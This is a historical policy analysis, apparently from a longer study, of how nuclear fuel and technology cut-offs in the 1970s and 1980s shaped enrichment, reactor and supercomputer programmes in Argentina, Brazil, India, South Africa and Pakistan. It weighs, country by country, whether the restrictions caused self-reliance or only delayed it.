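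### What Argentina got for its money

Castro Madero put the cost of the enrichment project at 62.5 million dollars over five years. His figure covers the work up to the announcement rather than a finished plant. This was a small part of a nuclear budget that exceeded a billion dollars a year after 1979, so the project did not have to compete very hard for money.

The finished plant was supposed to produce up to 20,000 SWU a year, about a sixth of what the one-gigawatt light-water reactor in the earlier example needs. It would also have been expensive to run. The CIA assumed 4,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU. At 40 dollars per megawatt-hour, the price used in that example, electricity alone would cost 160 dollars per SWU, more than the example's price for imported enrichment.

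The CIA expected full operation in 1987 or 1988, but Pilcaniyeu seems never to have reached commercial production. MercoPress (2014) describes its 1980s output as experimental. Sources disagree about when it stopped. World Nuclear News' *Argentina celebrates enrichment plant reactivation* gives its operating period as 1983 to 1989, whereas the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Argentina inaugurates its Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant (again)* (2015) dates the shutdown to 1996.

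Argentina announced in 2006 that it would restart the Pilcaniyeu plant, and spent 27 million dollars on reopening it. President Cristina Fernández attended ceremonies there in 2010 and 2015, and by 2015 the government was discussing an expansion to as much as 3 million SWU. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Argentina halts operations of the Pilcaniyeu enrichment facility* (2018) reports that a later government suspended operations. Thirty-five years after Castro Madero's announcement, Argentina had shown that it could enrich uranium but had no working plant.

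### Brazil's agreement with West Germany

Brazil, by contrast, bought an American light-water reactor, Angra I, and relied on the United States to enrich the fuel. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission withdrew its guarantee of that fuel, and Brazil learned that its only supplier might not deliver. Some historians attribute the withdrawal to India's nuclear test, but it also coincided with the American suspension of new enrichment orders.

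In June 1975 Brazil signed an agreement with West Germany for up to eight power reactors, only two of them firm commitments, together with enrichment, reprocessing and the rest of the fuel cycle. Hurtado de Mendoza calls the agreement the largest transfer of nuclear technology to a developing country. The loss of the American guarantee made the deal more attractive, but Brazil was already interested in enrichment and had reached a preliminary contract with German firms for an enrichment plant in 1971.

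In 1977 the Carter administration pressed West Germany and Brazil to drop enrichment and reprocessing from their nuclear deal, and both refused. But West Germany promised not to export any more reprocessing technology after this sale.

The agreement imposed stricter safeguards than those on most nuclear exports of the time. They covered the German equipment and plants Brazil might later build with the knowledge it had acquired. They did not cover plants Brazil developed independently, so they fell short of full-scope safeguards.

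Brazil had wanted centrifuges, but the Netherlands, a partner in Urenco, objected to the transfer, so West Germany offered its jet-nozzle process instead. The process blows a mixture of uranium gas and hydrogen at high speed around a tight curve. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the outside, and a sharp edge splits the stream in two. Nobody had proved the process on an industrial scale, and it used even more electricity than gaseous diffusion. Brazil eventually abandoned it without producing fuel commercially.

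### Why the navy built centrifuges

In 1979 the Brazilian navy started a secret centrifuge programme, part of what Brazilians call the "parallel programme" because it ran alongside the civil one. Its stated purpose was to fuel a nuclear-powered submarine. The navy first enriched uranium with its own centrifuges in 1982, and President José Sarney disclosed this in 1987. Because the centrifuges did not come from the German agreement, the IAEA had no right to inspect them.

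The jet nozzle's poor performance helps explain why the navy chose centrifuges, but not why it worked in secret. A civil operator with an inefficient plant could have developed a better one under safeguards. Brazil also adopted the nozzle because it could not get centrifuges on any terms, so that choice resulted from a denial rather than from conditions on supply.

The German safeguards did create an incentive to use a different process, because they also covered copies of the German technology and anyone who wanted uranium free of inspection had to avoid it. This mattered only because the navy already wanted such uranium, whereas the civil programme accepted the same conditions.

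Brazil and Argentina were intense rivals when Brazil approached West Germany. They were quarrelling over Itaipu, the giant dam that Brazil and Paraguay planned upstream of Argentina. *Parallel Power Play* (Dunlap, 2017) quotes the Argentine ambassador in Brasília, who in 1973 complained about a magazine article calling for a Brazilian bomb. He wondered whether Brazil, lagging in nuclear technology, would seek help from a foreign power.

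By the time the navy started work, however, the rivalry was easing. The two countries settled the dispute over the dam in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in May 1980. Pilcaniyeu cannot have prompted the navy's programme either, because Argentina kept the plant secret until 1983. Argentina's announcement of the plant may have helped the navy later. The CIA reported that the Brazilian officials most suspicious of Argentina were using the announcement to argue for research outside safeguards.

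None of the three explanations is enough by itself. The Brazilian programme most plausibly began because Brazil's navy wanted a submarine, and perhaps because some officers wanted the option of a weapon. The refusal to supply centrifuges and the weakness of the nozzle process then determined how the navy pursued enrichment, while Argentina's lead made the spending easier to defend. How far either country went towards a bomb remains disputed. Dunlap argues that neither government seriously pursued one, although he also refers to early-stage weapons programmes that both had ended by 1995.

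Two of the four checks, timing and prior preference, are less conclusive for Brazil than for Argentina. Brazil was interested in enrichment before 1974, but it had been willing to run its first power reactor on imported fuel, so unreliable supply may well have changed its policy. The navy's work then added a military purpose that the German deal lacked. The navy enriched uranium within about three years, but Brazil did not open a commercial plant using the navy's centrifuges until 2006, and that plant is still too small to end the country's need for imports.

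### Accepting inspection without giving up enrichment

Both countries eventually accepted the full-scope safeguards they had refused in the 1970s. The return of elected governments does not fully explain this change. Raúl Alfonsín, who became president of Argentina in December 1983, cut the nuclear budget because the country was short of money, but at first kept the military government's position on safeguards.

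The two governments built trust between themselves before they opened their plants to anyone else. Alfonsín took Sarney to Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Sarney showed Alfonsín the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre the following year. In 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants.

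Later that year the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-way agreement that placed all their nuclear material under safeguards. It came into force on 4 March 1994, according to an addendum to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 14 October 1981*. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

Unlike the American terms, these had Argentina and Brazil inspect each other on an equal basis and did not require either to give up enrichment. The equal inspections answered much of their old complaint that safeguards discriminated against countries without weapons. Both features lowered k, the burden of the conditions in the decision rule.

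Outside pressure continued, however. CNEA cancelled its unfinished reprocessing plant in 1991, after spending about $400 million on it, and Hurtado de Mendoza attributes the decision to American pressure. Suppliers with looser terms were disappearing too. In 1990 Germany, which both countries still needed to finish their reactors, made full-scope safeguards a condition of new nuclear exports. Argentina had avoided that condition in 1979 by buying from Germany's KWU rather than from Canada.

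## India: reactor fuel, heavy water and a supercomputer

India never accepted the full-scope safeguards that Argentina and Brazil eventually agreed to, and it faced three restrictions. The United States changed the terms on fuel for the Tarapur power station, north of Bombay, and then stopped supplying it. Canada abandoned a half-finished power station in Rajasthan. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell India the supercomputer it wanted and offered a smaller one under guard. India found another fuel supplier, finished the Rajasthan reactors itself, and bought the smaller computer while it began building its own.

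India already had reprocessing, one of the most sensitive nuclear technologies, before its 1974 nuclear explosion and the restrictions that followed. CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada partly paid for as foreign aid, started up in 1960, according to CCNR (1996), and a plant at Trombay, near Bombay, had been separating plutonium since the mid-1960s. The Department of Atomic Energy's *The Chain Reaction* describes a small test reactor, built in 1972, that ran on plutonium. The restrictions therefore cannot have caused India to learn reprocessing.

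### Tarapur: American fuel, then French

General Electric built Tarapur's two light-water reactors, which began commercial operation in 1969. In 1963, the United States had agreed to supply enriched uranium for them until October 1993, and India had agreed to use no other fuel. The foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, explained these terms in a debate in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament (*Supply of nuclear fuel by USA*, 1980). The safeguards covered only the fuel and the station.

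Fuel deliveries slowed before the law changed. In the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), Rao dated the first delays to 1975, when the US government revised its licensing procedures. A 7.6-tonne shipment due in September 1977 was then delayed while Congress debated the non-proliferation bill (Lok Sabha, 1978). Tarapur ran below capacity to save fuel.

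The Act's grace period led to a dispute in 1980. Two applications to export about 38 tons of fuel dated from September 1978 and August 1979, so both met the 18-month deadline for new applications. But neither shipment had left by March 1980, when the 24 months for first shipments ran out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American licensing agency, concluded that the full-scope condition applied and in May declined to license the shipments. The State Department answered that India had applied on time and that the American government had caused the delay. President Carter overruled the commission in June, and Congress let his decision stand. India received one of the two shipments.

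In *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), the record of two days of US Senate hearings, the State Department predicted that a cut-off would lead India to buy fuel elsewhere, recycle plutonium, or both, and would strengthen those Indians who wanted a complete fuel cycle free of foreign suppliers and inspectors. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told the senators that India was practising a kind of blackmail. Tarapur's used fuel already contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, and India claimed that it could do as it liked with this material if deliveries stopped.

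That threat helps explain why Washington did not simply abandon the agreement. American officials had settled on France as a replacement supplier by late 1979 because it was neither American nor Soviet, according to *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*. In April 1981 they suggested ending the agreement amicably, and in July 1982 they proposed that France take over the supply under the 1963 terms. France then asked for safeguards to continue after 1993, but Rao told the upper house that India would not agree (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982). France still took on the contract, at about 50,000 SWU a year, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*.

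The main result of the cut-off was therefore a new supplier, which the United States had chosen. The retroactive condition did not open any more Indian plants to inspectors, but the French deal kept inspectors at Tarapur. India's reprocessing skills probably helped it obtain these terms, since they made its threat to use the plutonium credible. In the 1980s India and the United States still disagreed about whether India had the right to use it. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984) argued that the 1963 agreement let the United States forbid India from extracting plutonium from the fuel, both before and after 1993.

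### How far India replaced the fuel

India could make reactor fuel from enriched uranium, but it could not enrich enough uranium for Tarapur. France sent uranium as a gas, and a state factory in Hyderabad made it into pellets and loaded them into rods. Kanavi (1993), in the *Business India* article *Fuel for Controversy*, calls this a major advance on the early years, when the United States had shipped finished rods. The switch to France did not cause the advance. The State Department had already mentioned an Indian fabrication plant in 1980, when the plant was short of American uranium.

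Enriching uranium at home made little commercial sense for India. Only Tarapur's two reactors needed enriched uranium, and India planned to run its other power reactors on natural uranium. At the illustrative cost gap of 300 dollars per SWU used earlier, making 50,000 SWU a year would have cost India about 15 million dollars more annually than importing them. India still had no large-scale enrichment in 1993, fifteen years after the American law.

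France also stopped supplying fuel that year. It had joined the NPT in 1992 and wanted full-scope safeguards, which India again refused. India then turned to mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides, using plutonium from Tarapur's own used fuel. It had tested some bundles in CIRUS and planned to use the fuel on a large scale in 1995. The IAEA cleared the plan in early 1994, and Down To Earth's *US lifts embargo* (1994) reported this as a sign that the United States had finally conceded India's right to reprocess the fuel. The State Department's forecast of plutonium recycling was starting to come true, but more than a decade later and only after France had also stopped supplying fuel. The mixed-oxide fuel was inferior to the fuel it replaced, since the reactors would need reloading every nine months instead of every eighteen. Tarapur later ran on fuel from China, France and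 Russia, as NS Energy reports.

The station also lost output. Its reactors were designed for 210 megawatts each but were later limited to 160, a cut of almost a quarter. Kanavi blames an American embargo on spare parts, whereas NS Energy links the cut to the secondary steam generators. Both may be right, if India could not get the parts to repair the generators. Between 1985 and 1990 each reactor produced 64 per cent of its maximum output at the lower rating, according to the Lok Sabha Standing Committee on Energy's *Nuclear Plant Safety and Spent Fuel Management* (1994). That is about 49 per cent of its maximum output at the original rating.

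The loss of enriched uranium also affected an experimental breeder reactor at Kalpakkam, near Madras. Science Chronicle (2015) reports that India could no longer import enriched uranium for the standard mixed-oxide fuel after 1974, so it developed an unusual mixture of uranium and plutonium carbides. The carbide fuel worked, but India had little further use for its ability to make it, because the larger breeder that followed was designed for mixed oxide. Science Chronicle argues that using mixed oxide, which was already proven, from the start would have shortened the development of Indian breeders.

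### Canada leaves Rajasthan

Canada agreed in 1963 to supply a 200-megawatt heavy-water reactor for Rajasthan, modelled on its Douglas Point plant, which did not enter service until 1967. According to Kanavi (1996), Canada offered attractive terms and let Indian engineers help develop the design. Indian factories made about 55 per cent of the first reactor and 75 per cent of the second. The government told the Lok Sabha (1972) that India had by then produced the first reactor's control system and half of its initial fuel.

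Canada suspended its assistance within four days of India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974, The Hindu reports. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told the Rajya Sabha that August that the stoppage had set back the second reactor "to some extent". Her government had expected it to start in 1976, but it did not enter commercial operation until April 1981. Canada's suspension probably delayed it by five years at most, since Indian projects also ran late for other reasons.

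Indian engineers had to finish the second reactor without their Canadian partners and take over responsibility for the design. They had some preparation, because the government had already started two more reactors near Madras, in 1967 and 1971, with Indian engineers responsible for the design and only about 10 per cent of the cost in foreign currency. Canada's withdrawal therefore forced India to depend sooner on skills it had already decided to acquire.

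Heavy water was harder to replace. For more than a decade after Canada withdrew, India could build reactors but could not reliably supply them with heavy water. Each reactor needs a large initial stock, and India's early production was small. A new plant opened at Tuticorin in July 1978, but the country still relied on imports. By May 1983 the Soviet Union had delivered 131 of the 256 tons it had promised for Rajasthan. The Wisconsin Project also reports that India smuggled in Soviet, Chinese and Norwegian heavy water through a German broker between 1982 and 1987, and used it in reactors that made plutonium for weapons.

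India based a long line of domestic reactors on the Rajasthan design. At Narora, in the north, engineers drew up a standard 220-megawatt version that could withstand moderate earthquakes, and India repeated it at Kakrapar, Kaiga and Rajasthan. India scaled the design up to 540 megawatts in the 2000s and then to 700, as CAPS's *India’s Nuclear Power Journey* (2024) recounts.

### Lost output and the 2008 waiver

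The early heavy-water reactors often performed badly, but the pattern does not suggest that Canada's departure was the main cause. From 1985 to 1990 Rajasthan's second reactor, which India had finished alone, produced 69 per cent of its maximum output. The first, which Canada had helped to complete, produced 15 per cent because of a leak in a radiation shield. The Madras reactors reached 49 and 41 per cent after failures in their turbines, a transformer and pipework inside the reactor vessels. Canadian engineers might have shortened some of the repairs, but their design also had faults.

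The programme was also short of money. The second Madras reactor took fifteen years from its start in 1971 to commercial operation in 1986, against a world average of seven or eight years, according to the head of the state nuclear company in 1993. He and his colleagues complained more about low electricity prices and unpaid bills from state utilities than about foreign technology. India had 1,720 megawatts of nuclear capacity in early 1994. The government had proposed 5,700 megawatts by 2002, but budget cuts stopped it from starting the new projects.

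India built reactors that run on natural uranium so that it would not depend on foreign enrichment, but its own uranium deposits were poor. By 2008 its mines could not keep up with demand, its reactors were running at roughly half capacity, and it needed to import uranium.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group ended this shortage in September 2008 by allowing its members to sell to India without requiring full-scope safeguards. In return, India promised to separate its civil plants from its military ones, put the civil plants under IAEA safeguards and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India* says that being largely shut out of nuclear trade for 34 years had hampered the country's civil programme.

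Delays continued after India gained access to foreign supply. India began building two 700-megawatt reactors at Kakrapar in November 2010 and planned to finish them in five years. The first started its chain reaction in July 2020 and the second in December 2023. An Indian liability law has also limited purchases of foreign reactors since 2010. These later delays make it hard to blame the embargo for all of India's slow progress before 2008.

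### The Cray and PARAM

India wanted at least two American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon, but they could also help design nuclear weapons. After a year of deadlock, the two governments tentatively agreed in December 1986 on safeguards for one $15 million machine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. They signed two final agreements in October 1987, one on the sale and one on guidelines for future computer exports, the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

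The United States would not release the Cray X-MP/24 to India. It offered the X-MP/14, which used the same processors but had a lower capacity, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987). The machine went to a weather-forecasting centre in New Delhi and remained under direct American security until 1994. India thus faced denial and conditional supply at the same time. The minister who announced the terms said the two governments would consult regularly, so that exports kept pace with technology and with "India's increasing capability". Building computers at home could therefore help India buy better ones abroad.

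In 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which produced its first PARAM machine within three years. PARAM divided each problem among many cheap processors that exchanged messages, instead of using one or two very fast ones. The programme cost 370 million rupees and took 300 person-years of work, at a time when an advanced Cray cost as much as 300 million rupees, according to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993). India spent not much more than the price of one Cray on a design it could reproduce. C-DAC priced a PARAM at about 350,000 dollars and found buyers in Canada, Britain, Germany and Russia.

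How fast PARAM seems depends heavily on which machine it is compared with. The table gives theoretical peak speeds in gigaflops, or billions of arithmetic operations a second.

| Machine | Date | Peak (gigaflops) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cray X-MP/14, offered to India | 1987 | about 0.2 |
| Cray X-MP/24, refused | 1987 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| PARAM 8600 | about 1993 | 6 |
| Thinking Machines CM-5, the fastest ranked machine | June 1993 | 131 |

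PARAM's peak speed was more than ten times that of the refused Cray, but PARAM came about six years later, when the fastest American machine had some twenty times PARAM's peak. The refused Cray had not been among the fastest machines in 1987 either. Peak speed also overstates PARAM's advantage, because many processors reach it only if a program divides neatly among them, while existing weather programs could run on one or two fast processors.

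Some Indian comparisons were more favorable to PARAM. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* put a later PARAM's peak at two gigaflops, "theoretically 10 times" that of Cray's J-90. This implies a J-90 peak of 0.2 gigaflops, which is the peak of just one of its processors, and Cray sold J-90s with up to 32.

PARAM was indigenous in that C-DAC could build it without Cray, but it ran on imported processors. The first model used transputers, chips from the British firm Inmos that were designed to work in groups. If suppliers had also refused to sell India such chips, C-DAC would have needed a much longer and more expensive programme.

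When a later Cray sale to India collapsed in the early 1990s, Americans disagreed about what their policy had achieved. *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021), a page on a Cray history site, quotes both sides. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the deal a horror story for American business and for nonproliferation. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigned against nuclear exports, said that India's need to develop its own machine vindicated the policy of making a Cray hard to buy. Milhollin was right that India lost time. But India's sales of the PARAM abroad support Workman, because the United States had no say over who bought one.

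Indian developers had reason to fear the end of the restrictions. By the time American companies were offering much more advanced Crays in India, C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs, four of them abroad. By then it had also lost several important engineers to Silicon Graphics, Cray's partner. One person interviewed by Down To Earth feared that Indian users would neglect domestic development once they had Crays, and that the US government would then refuse them the latest models again.

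### Self-reliance or lost time

The four checks give different answers for the three restrictions.

| Check | Tarapur fuel | Heavy-water reactors | Supercomputers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the programme start first? | Reprocessing did; large-scale use of mixed-oxide fuel did not | Yes, including the Madras reactors | No, C-DAC dates from 1988 |
| Did India already prefer autonomy? | Partly, though it accepted 30 years of American fuel | Yes | Unclear, as it first tried to buy |
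| What did the restriction change? | The supplier, and later the type of fuel | When India took over, and how much heavy water it had to make | Probably whether the state programme existed at all |
| What did independence cost? | Lost output, with no large-scale enrichment by 1993 | Up to five years on one reactor, and later a uranium shortage | 370 million rupees and three years, for a machine well below the frontier |

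A 2026 essay from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, uses India's space programme to argue for self-reliance. It argues that India responded to missile-technology controls by developing cheap satellite launches, and that the constraint itself drove the innovation. PARAM fits this account fairly well, but the reactors do not, because India had chosen to build its own before Canada left. With continued Canadian help, India would probably have built similar reactors sooner, and with imported uranium it could have run them at higher output. The view that the restrictions mainly delayed India is therefore more convincing for nuclear power, although shortages of money also caused delays.

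The delay mostly held back India's electricity generation, not its weapons program. CIRUS was already running without IAEA safeguards, and India kept making plutonium and tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. The 2008 waiver brought more of India's civil reactors under inspection but not its military plants, so India regained access to foreign fuel without meeting the condition Congress set in 1978.

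## Pakistan and South Africa: enrichment programmes older than the cut-offs

India could already reprocess fuel when its suppliers changed their terms. South Africa and Pakistan had likewise started work on enrichment before they lost foreign supply in the mid-1970s, so the cut-offs cannot have started either programme. In South Africa's case, the enrichment plant helped to cause the cut-off. Both countries would still appear on a list of those that suffered a cut-off and then armed themselves, because both later made bombs from enriched uranium.

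### South Africa chose enrichment while American fuel was arriving

The United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with South Africa in 1957 and sold it SAFARI-1, a 20-megawatt research reactor near Pretoria that started up in March 1965. The reactor ran on highly enriched American uranium under IAEA safeguards. *Into the Cold War*, a history of South Africa's early nuclear industry, describes how scientists who had trained abroad returned in the 1960s and proposed a uranium enrichment process and a power reactor that would run on natural uranium. The government could not afford both projects. By late 1967 the enrichment process worked in the laboratory, and the cabinet chose it.

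Argentina and India had chosen natural-uranium reactors partly to avoid depending on foreign enrichment. South Africa instead developed its own enrichment process, and later had to buy power reactors abroad. The process spun uranium gas at high speed inside a stationary tube, separating the heavier molecules much as a centrifuge does.

Prime Minister John Vorster announced the process on 20 July 1970. He said enrichment would add value to South African uranium and save the cost of enriching it overseas. Construction of a pilot plant at Valindaba, next to the research centre, began in August 1971. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* dates the plant's first stages to late 1974 and the full cascade to March 1977. *Into the Cold War* has the plant operating in May 1975.

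American fuel kept arriving for most of this time. The last shipment for SAFARI-1 left in November 1975. *South African Nuclear Problem*, a set of State Department papers (Christopher and Nimetz, 1980), dates the formal hold on further shipments to mid-1976 in one place and to 1977 in another. South Africa had proven its enrichment process in the laboratory at least eight years before either date.

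South Africa's enrichment programme helped cause the cut-off. South Africa refused to put the pilot plant under safeguards in 1974, and members of Congress then objected to the fuel shipments because of that refusal, according to the Wilson Center's *Advance Warning*. The Ford administration at first defended the exports. Because a sensitive programme can provoke a cut-off, counting only the countries that experienced both will make the cut-off look like a cause.

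### Expecting a cut-off

The cut-off came too late to have caused the programme, but a government can also build because it expects a cut-off. South Africa had reason to expect one, since fewer governments were willing to deal with it openly after the Sharpeville massacre of 1960 and its departure from the Commonwealth in 1961. *Into the Cold War* lists this isolation among the reasons South Africa wanted self-sufficiency in fuel. In the decision rule, South Africa probably put p, the yearly chance of losing supply, well above zero in the 1960s, even though Washington renewed the cooperation agreement for ten years in 1967.

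This helps the critics less than it might seem, because South Africa feared a boycott over apartheid, and milder nuclear conditions would not have removed that risk. Its leaders also saw advanced technology as a way to justify white rule and hoped to earn money by exporting enriched uranium. The weapons programme also started early, with research on nuclear explosives that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies traces to 1969 and 1971. By 1977 South Africa had built a full-scale bomb without its uranium core and dug two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert.

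### What the fuel dispute changed

The loss of fuel supplies affected the SAFARI-1 reactor first. Its operators cut its power from 20 megawatts to 5 to save fuel, which slowed the research done there. NZPA's *U.S. delays shipment of uranium to S. Africa* reported that South Africa was still waiting in August 1977 for a licence for 26 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Two years later South Africa announced that it had developed its own fuel for the reactor, enriched to 45 per cent.

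South Africa has since used part of its stock of highly enriched uranium to fuel SAFARI-1 and to make medical isotopes, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019). The cut-off gave the pilot plant this civil use but does not explain how much the plant produced. The reactor would consume just over 2 kilograms of uranium-235 a year at 5 megawatts, but South Africa ended up with several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium, including what it had made for weapons.

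The dispute over the Koeberg power station, near Cape Town, involved far more fuel. In 1974 South Africa had contracted for the United States to enrich uranium for Koeberg's two French-built reactors, with shipments to begin in 1981. In June 1978 the American negotiator Gerard Smith offered to supply both Koeberg and SAFARI-1 and to block any United Nations action against the deliveries. In return, South Africa would have had to join the NPT and put Valindaba under safeguards, but it never answered the offer.

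Officials in Pretoria disagreed about the offer. The Wilson Center's *How the Carter Administration Pursued Non-Proliferation Policies* reports that the state electricity company, ESKOM, favoured joining the treaty to secure its fuel, while the Atomic Energy Board resisted because of Valindaba. South Africa's ambassador in Washington, Donald Sole, said the country should seriously consider signing if Koeberg mattered more than the secrecy of Valindaba.

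Compliance would not have guaranteed the fuel, however. A South African delegation held further talks in Washington that November. *Matters Arising from the South African-American Talks held in Washington* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1978), the delegation's top-secret report to Pretoria, says that the Americans would not consider an export licence unless South Africa signed the treaty, and would give no firm assurance even if it did. Sole suggested signing with a proviso that South Africa could leave if a treaty member refused it fuel. The delegates also quoted Spurgeon Keeny, an American arms-control official who had warned the Senate that customers who lacked confidence in American supply might turn to their own enrichment plants. They saw this worry as a source of bargaining power, and recommended further talks partly so that the United States would not put pressure on France.

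A condition persuades a buyer only if meeting it makes supply more secure. South Africa doubted that meeting the offer's condition would do so, and critics of the 1978 Act have good reason to stress this defect. But the Atomic Energy Board wanted to keep inspectors out of a plant that was making weapons material, so a firmer guarantee of supply might have failed too.

In 1980 France proposed to supply Koeberg's first two or three years of fuel on the same conditions. Christopher and Nimetz record that some officials wanted to accept quickly, arguing that Western leverage would shrink as Valindaba expanded. Christopher sent the proposal back for more study. In March 1981 South Africa was still worried about fuel for both Koeberg and SAFARI-1, according to its foreign ministry's *Directive for Discussions of Nuclear Matters with United States Authorities*. South Africa then bought enriched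 uranium in Europe with the help of American brokers. Nuclear Weapon Archive concludes that the dispute cost the country some money but did not delay the power station.

### A smaller plant with a different purpose

South Africa had planned a large commercial enrichment plant before the last American shipment. An April 1975 newspaper report in Papers Past put its expected output at about 2,400 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, and *Into the Cold War* gives its planned capacity as 5 million SWU. Most of the output was meant for export. South Africa could not raise the foreign capital and settled for 300,000 SWU a year, about 50% more than Koeberg needed.

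The project shrank by 94 per cent despite the fuel dispute, but the dispute gave the smaller plant a purpose that the export plant had lacked, which was to insure Koeberg against a cut-off. On the illustrative figures used earlier, making Koeberg's 200,000 SWU at home would cost 60 million dollars a year more than importing them, while a year without fuel would cost about 590 million. The plant would therefore be worth building if the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeded about 10 per cent. With Washington refusing licences, South Africa could reasonably put the chance higher, at least until it found other suppliers.

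### Pakistan's two routes to a bomb

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's new president, told a meeting of scientists in January 1972 that he wanted a nuclear weapon. He had taken office after Pakistan lost a war with India, and his project became more urgent when India conducted a nuclear test in 1974, before any supplier had cut Pakistan off.

Work on enrichment began soon afterwards. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, offered Bhutto his help in 1974. He returned home in December 1975 with stolen centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and took charge of his own laboratory in July 1976. Canada did not end its nuclear cooperation with Pakistan until 23 December 1976.

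Pakistan was also pursuing plutonium. In 1974 a French company contracted to build a reprocessing plant at Chashma, and in early 1976 France and Pakistan agreed with the IAEA on safeguards for the plant. Under American pressure, France then asked Pakistan to accept a different design, which would leave the plutonium mixed with uranium and so harder to use in a bomb. Pakistan refused this retroactive condition, and France withdrew in 1978.

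Khan's laboratory was two years old by then, so Pakistan had already taken up centrifuges, though the French withdrawal may have moved money and attention to them. The withdrawal probably did more to slow the plutonium route, although Pakistan had little uninspected fuel to reprocess. Its first unsafeguarded plutonium production reactor started up only in 1998. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Cleary reviews American efforts to stop such projects in Pakistan and several other countries, and finds that underlying trends generally influenced a government's decision more than diplomatic manoeuvres did.

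### Making fuel for Karachi

Canada's withdrawal had its clearest effect on electricity. The Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP) was a 137-megawatt Canadian heavy-water reactor that had run since 1971 under IAEA safeguards. Pakistan lost its supply of fuel, heavy water, spare parts and technical information. Unlike India at Tarapur, it could not change suppliers, because only Canadian manufacturers made fuel of this design, according to FAS's *Karachi / KANUPP*.

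The operators first made the remaining fuel last longer. They had been spreading power evenly across the reactor by leaving fuel in the centre after it was due for replacement. From April 1977 they replaced that fuel when it came due and let power peak in the centre. To keep the centre from overheating, they lowered the reactor's total output to 105 megawatts, almost a quarter below the plant's capacity. Salim, Ahmed and Butt, in *Experience in the Manufacture and Performance of CANDU Fuel for KANUPP*, report that each tonne of uranium then yielded about 22 per cent more energy. The operators did not begin to reverse the change until July 1986.

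Pakistan meanwhile learned to make the fuel. Between 1973 and 1975, before Canada left, its chemists had studied how to turn uranium concentrate into uranium dioxide powder, and a pilot plant followed in 1978. Workers pressed the powder into pellets, baked them, sealed them in zirconium-alloy tubes and welded nineteen tubes into a bundle. The first Pakistani fuel entered the reactor in July 1980, and the last Canadian fuel had left it by August 1990. None of the more than 6,000 Pakistani bundles used by the mid-1990s had leaked, whereas 13 Canadian ones had. This comparison makes the Pakistani fuel look better than it was, because the early failures probably came from raising the reactor's power too fast.

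Further restrictions pushed Pakistan to make more of the inputs itself. Shabbir explains in *Experience in CANDU Fuel for KANUPP and Establishment of Supporting Facilities* that limits on the sale of zirconium-alloy tubing endangered the fuel supply, so the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission built plants to make the alloy and the tubes. Shabbir ran the commission's fuel work and had good reason to present this as a success, but the sequence of events is credible. Qureshi recounts that Pakistani engineers also made spare parts and replaced KANUPP's computers.

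Making fuel for the Karachi reactor was a separate achievement from building the bomb. The fuel used natural uranium, so Pakistan did not learn enrichment by making it, and inspectors tracked the fuel before, during and after its use. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan* also describes the weapons programme as independent of the civil fuel cycle. Domestic uranium mining may have helped both, since Khan's centrifuges also needed uranium that no foreign supplier could inspect.

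### How indigenous the programmes were

South Africa developed its own enrichment process, but with considerable foreign help. A. J. A. Roux, who led the Atomic Energy Board, acknowledged in 1976 that early American training had been indispensable. Between 1970 and 1975 South Africa conducted studies with France's atomic energy commission and with the German company STEAG, which was developing the jet-nozzle process that Brazil later bought. South Africa withheld the most sensitive details of its own process from the Germans. It also imported many parts for the larger plant, used secret networks to buy machine tools and furnaces, and reportedly obtained 60 tonnes of lightly enriched uranium gas from China. The Institute for Science and International Security nevertheless judges that South Africa depended less on imports than Pakistan did.

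Pakistan built its centrifuges from stolen designs and bought many of the components from European companies. China reportedly supplied a bomb design and some highly enriched uranium. It is uncertain how much time this help saved, and R. Scott Kemp's comparison of centrifuge programmes gives reason to doubt that theft was essential. Pakistan did learn to reproduce the machines. In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba (2004) describe reports that Khan's laboratory began sending centrifuge blueprints and parts to North Korea in about 1998.

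Pakistan and South Africa, like Argentina, could buy much of what they needed to build enrichment plants while suppliers were withholding reactor fuel. The fuel cut-offs therefore affected safeguarded civil reactors but did little to hinder the weapons programmes.

### Applying the four checks

Dates help most when they separate each programme into stages.

| Programme | Before the restriction | Restriction | Afterwards |
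| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa's pilot plant | Laboratory proof in 1967, construction from 1971 | Last US fuel for SAFARI-1, November 1975 | Full cascade in 1977, own reactor fuel announced in 1979 |
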